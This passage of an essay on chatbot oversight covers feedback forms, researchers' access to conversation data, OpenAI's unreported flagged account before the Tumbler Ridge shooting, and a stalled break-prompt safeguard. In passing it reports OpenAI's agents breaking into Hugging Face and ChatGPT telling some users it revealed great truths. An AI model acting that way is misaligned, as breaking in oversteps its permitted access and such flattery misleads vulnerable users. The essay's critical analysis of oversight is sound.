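The minimum form of feedback is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, the user can choose a category (wrong, incomplete, unsafe, unclear or other), describe the problem, attach a screenshot and leave an email address. The product's owner or a delegate regularly reviews the feedback and rates problems by severity. For a system to stay in use, the owner should be able to say that a person will see any complaint and that repeated problems will lead to changes. For higher-risk uses, people must be able to escalate a problem to a human, and the state is still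 working on further requirements.

This guidance puts a named role in charge and treats "unsafe" as a separate kind of complaint, which many feedback forms don't. But "regularly" could mean daily or quarterly, and the guidance sets no deadline for any level of severity. The "unsafe" category appears only after a thumbs-down, so users who are pleased with a dangerous answer never see it. A promise to fix repeated problems is also too weak for an answer that recommends a fatal dose, which should lead to a change the first time.

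### Should outsiders have a right to the data?

Outside researchers currently see what companies choose to show them. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to investigate. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI set the terms. The investigators had a few days in its offices. Their scope covered roughly the week of the breach and excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after that week.

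In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026) argues that researchers' access to data should be a legal right because companies can withdraw access they grant voluntarily. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, gives examples from social media. Facebook suspended the accounts of researchers studying its political advertising in 2021, its parent company Meta shut down the research tool CrowdTangle in 2024, and Twitter began charging academics up to tens of thousands of dollars a month for data that had been free. The EU's Digital Services Act has since given researchers a right to data from large platforms to study systemic risks.

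The case may be stronger for chat assistants, because only the user and the company can see a private conversation, whereas researchers can study much of a social network from public posts. Belli objects that under the AI Act and California's AI safety law, SB 53, companies still mostly choose their own tests and define what counts as harmful. The EU code of practice asks developers of the most capable models to give independent evaluators free access to the models, but evaluators can't learn from a model how many people have complained about it.

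That privacy is also the best argument against access. People tell chat assistants things they have told nobody else. Cox (2026) used leaked documents in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* to show that contractors were reading real ChatGPT conversations to help improve the model. OpenAI first runs the text through a filter that removes names, addresses and similar details. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* quotes OpenAI's admission that the filter can miss "uncommon identifying information". Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation confidential. Mandatory access to raw text would let more people read such conversations, when many users don't know that anyone reads them already.

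Pratt and Tanjaya add two obstacles, trade secrets and the fear of legal scrutiny. A company that expects to hand over its complaint log also has a reason to record less in it, unless the law specifies what the log must contain.

These objections are much weaker against a right to see counts. A regulator could require a large provider to publish how many conversations it had, how many its detectors flagged, how many a person reviewed, how long the review took and what followed. Researchers could also send questions for the provider to run on its data, as in Anthropic's pilot, and an auditor could check the answers. Small groups would still need protection, but such figures would help with disputes like the one over ChatGPT's alerts to parents.

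### The flagged account in the Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) first reported how OpenAI had responded internally. Over several days in June 2025, the suspect described scenarios involving gun violence, and an automated system flagged her messages. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some, who thought the messages pointed to real violence, urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided not to. OpenAI banned the account and told the newspaper that her activity hadn't met its standard for a referral, which requires a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm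 to others.

The detector worked and people read what it flagged, but the threshold kept the warning from going further. In June the attack was still eight months away, so the case could have failed a rule that required imminent danger even if the reviewers had judged her perfectly.

The ban also caused OpenAI to lose track of her. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reports that she soon moved to a second account and used it until February, including for conversations about firearms and mass shootings. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine's questions. O’Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that OpenAI has a system for detecting people who return after a ban. But OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public.

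We can't know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The Wall Street Journal reports that local police had already visited her home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. A warning could have prompted them to return or added little to what they already knew.

Needless referrals also do harm. OpenAI told the newspaper that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress of an unnecessary police visit. If 1 in 10,000 people who wrote such messages later attacked someone, referring them all would send the police 9,999 false alarms for every real one. O'Leary's letter doesn't include the number of accounts OpenAI flags, bans or refers, so outsiders can't judge whether the threshold was reasonable for the cases OpenAI had to sort. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, prioritizes transparency over more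 police reports.

OpenAI could also have chosen a response between a ban and a call to the police, such as sending the case to an outside expert in threat assessment or watching more closely for a new account. Either would do less harm than a needless police visit, so weaker evidence would justify it.

#### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already made its referral criteria more flexible, because a dangerous user may not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. She said the new criteria would have led OpenAI to refer the account it banned in June. Mental-health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the automated thresholds.

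The letter dates the work with experts on the new criteria only to "several months ago". Global News asked exactly when the changes had taken effect and reported no answer. The date matters because a provider that lowers its threshold should apply the new threshold to old cases. If OpenAI had changed the criteria before February and rechecked the previous summer's flags, it might have referred her before the attack.

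Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, later asked OpenAI for a review of this kind, in which it would reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). He then said OpenAI would do so, but a spokesperson didn't specifically confirm it, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

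In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a letter to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company hadn't alerted the authorities (Fortune, 2026). A policy OpenAI published the same month describes a deeper investigation, with structured criteria, for cases that show signs of serious real-world harm. It also allows the company to contact other people well placed to help. In May, OpenAI announced updates meant to recognise risk that builds over time in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026).

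Litigation is now under way over who decided in June 2025 not to alert the police. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports allegations that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled recommendations to do so. The company denies this. If the allegation is true, the people with authority over a safety decision were also responsible for the company's reputation. British Columbia has also sued OpenAI in California over the missing warning, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

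### A safeguard that waited for months

Warnings can also stall without anyone deciding to reject them. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times article reproduced by the MIT Media Lab, reports that OpenAI and the lab studied heavy users of ChatGPT and published troubling findings in March 2025. That same month, OpenAI executives were receiving emails from users about strange conversations in which ChatGPT had seemed to reveal great truths to them.

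The study had given the safety researchers the idea of suggesting a break to people in very long sessions, but they weren't sure how hard to push the product team for it. Three employees told the newspaper that some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough. The proposal lapsed and was revived only months later, after reports of how badly some users had been affected.

The critics may have been right about the study, but a suggestion to take a break is a minor change and easy to withdraw. Much weaker evidence would have been enough to justify trying it on a random half of long sessions, and that trial would have produced better evidence than the study did.
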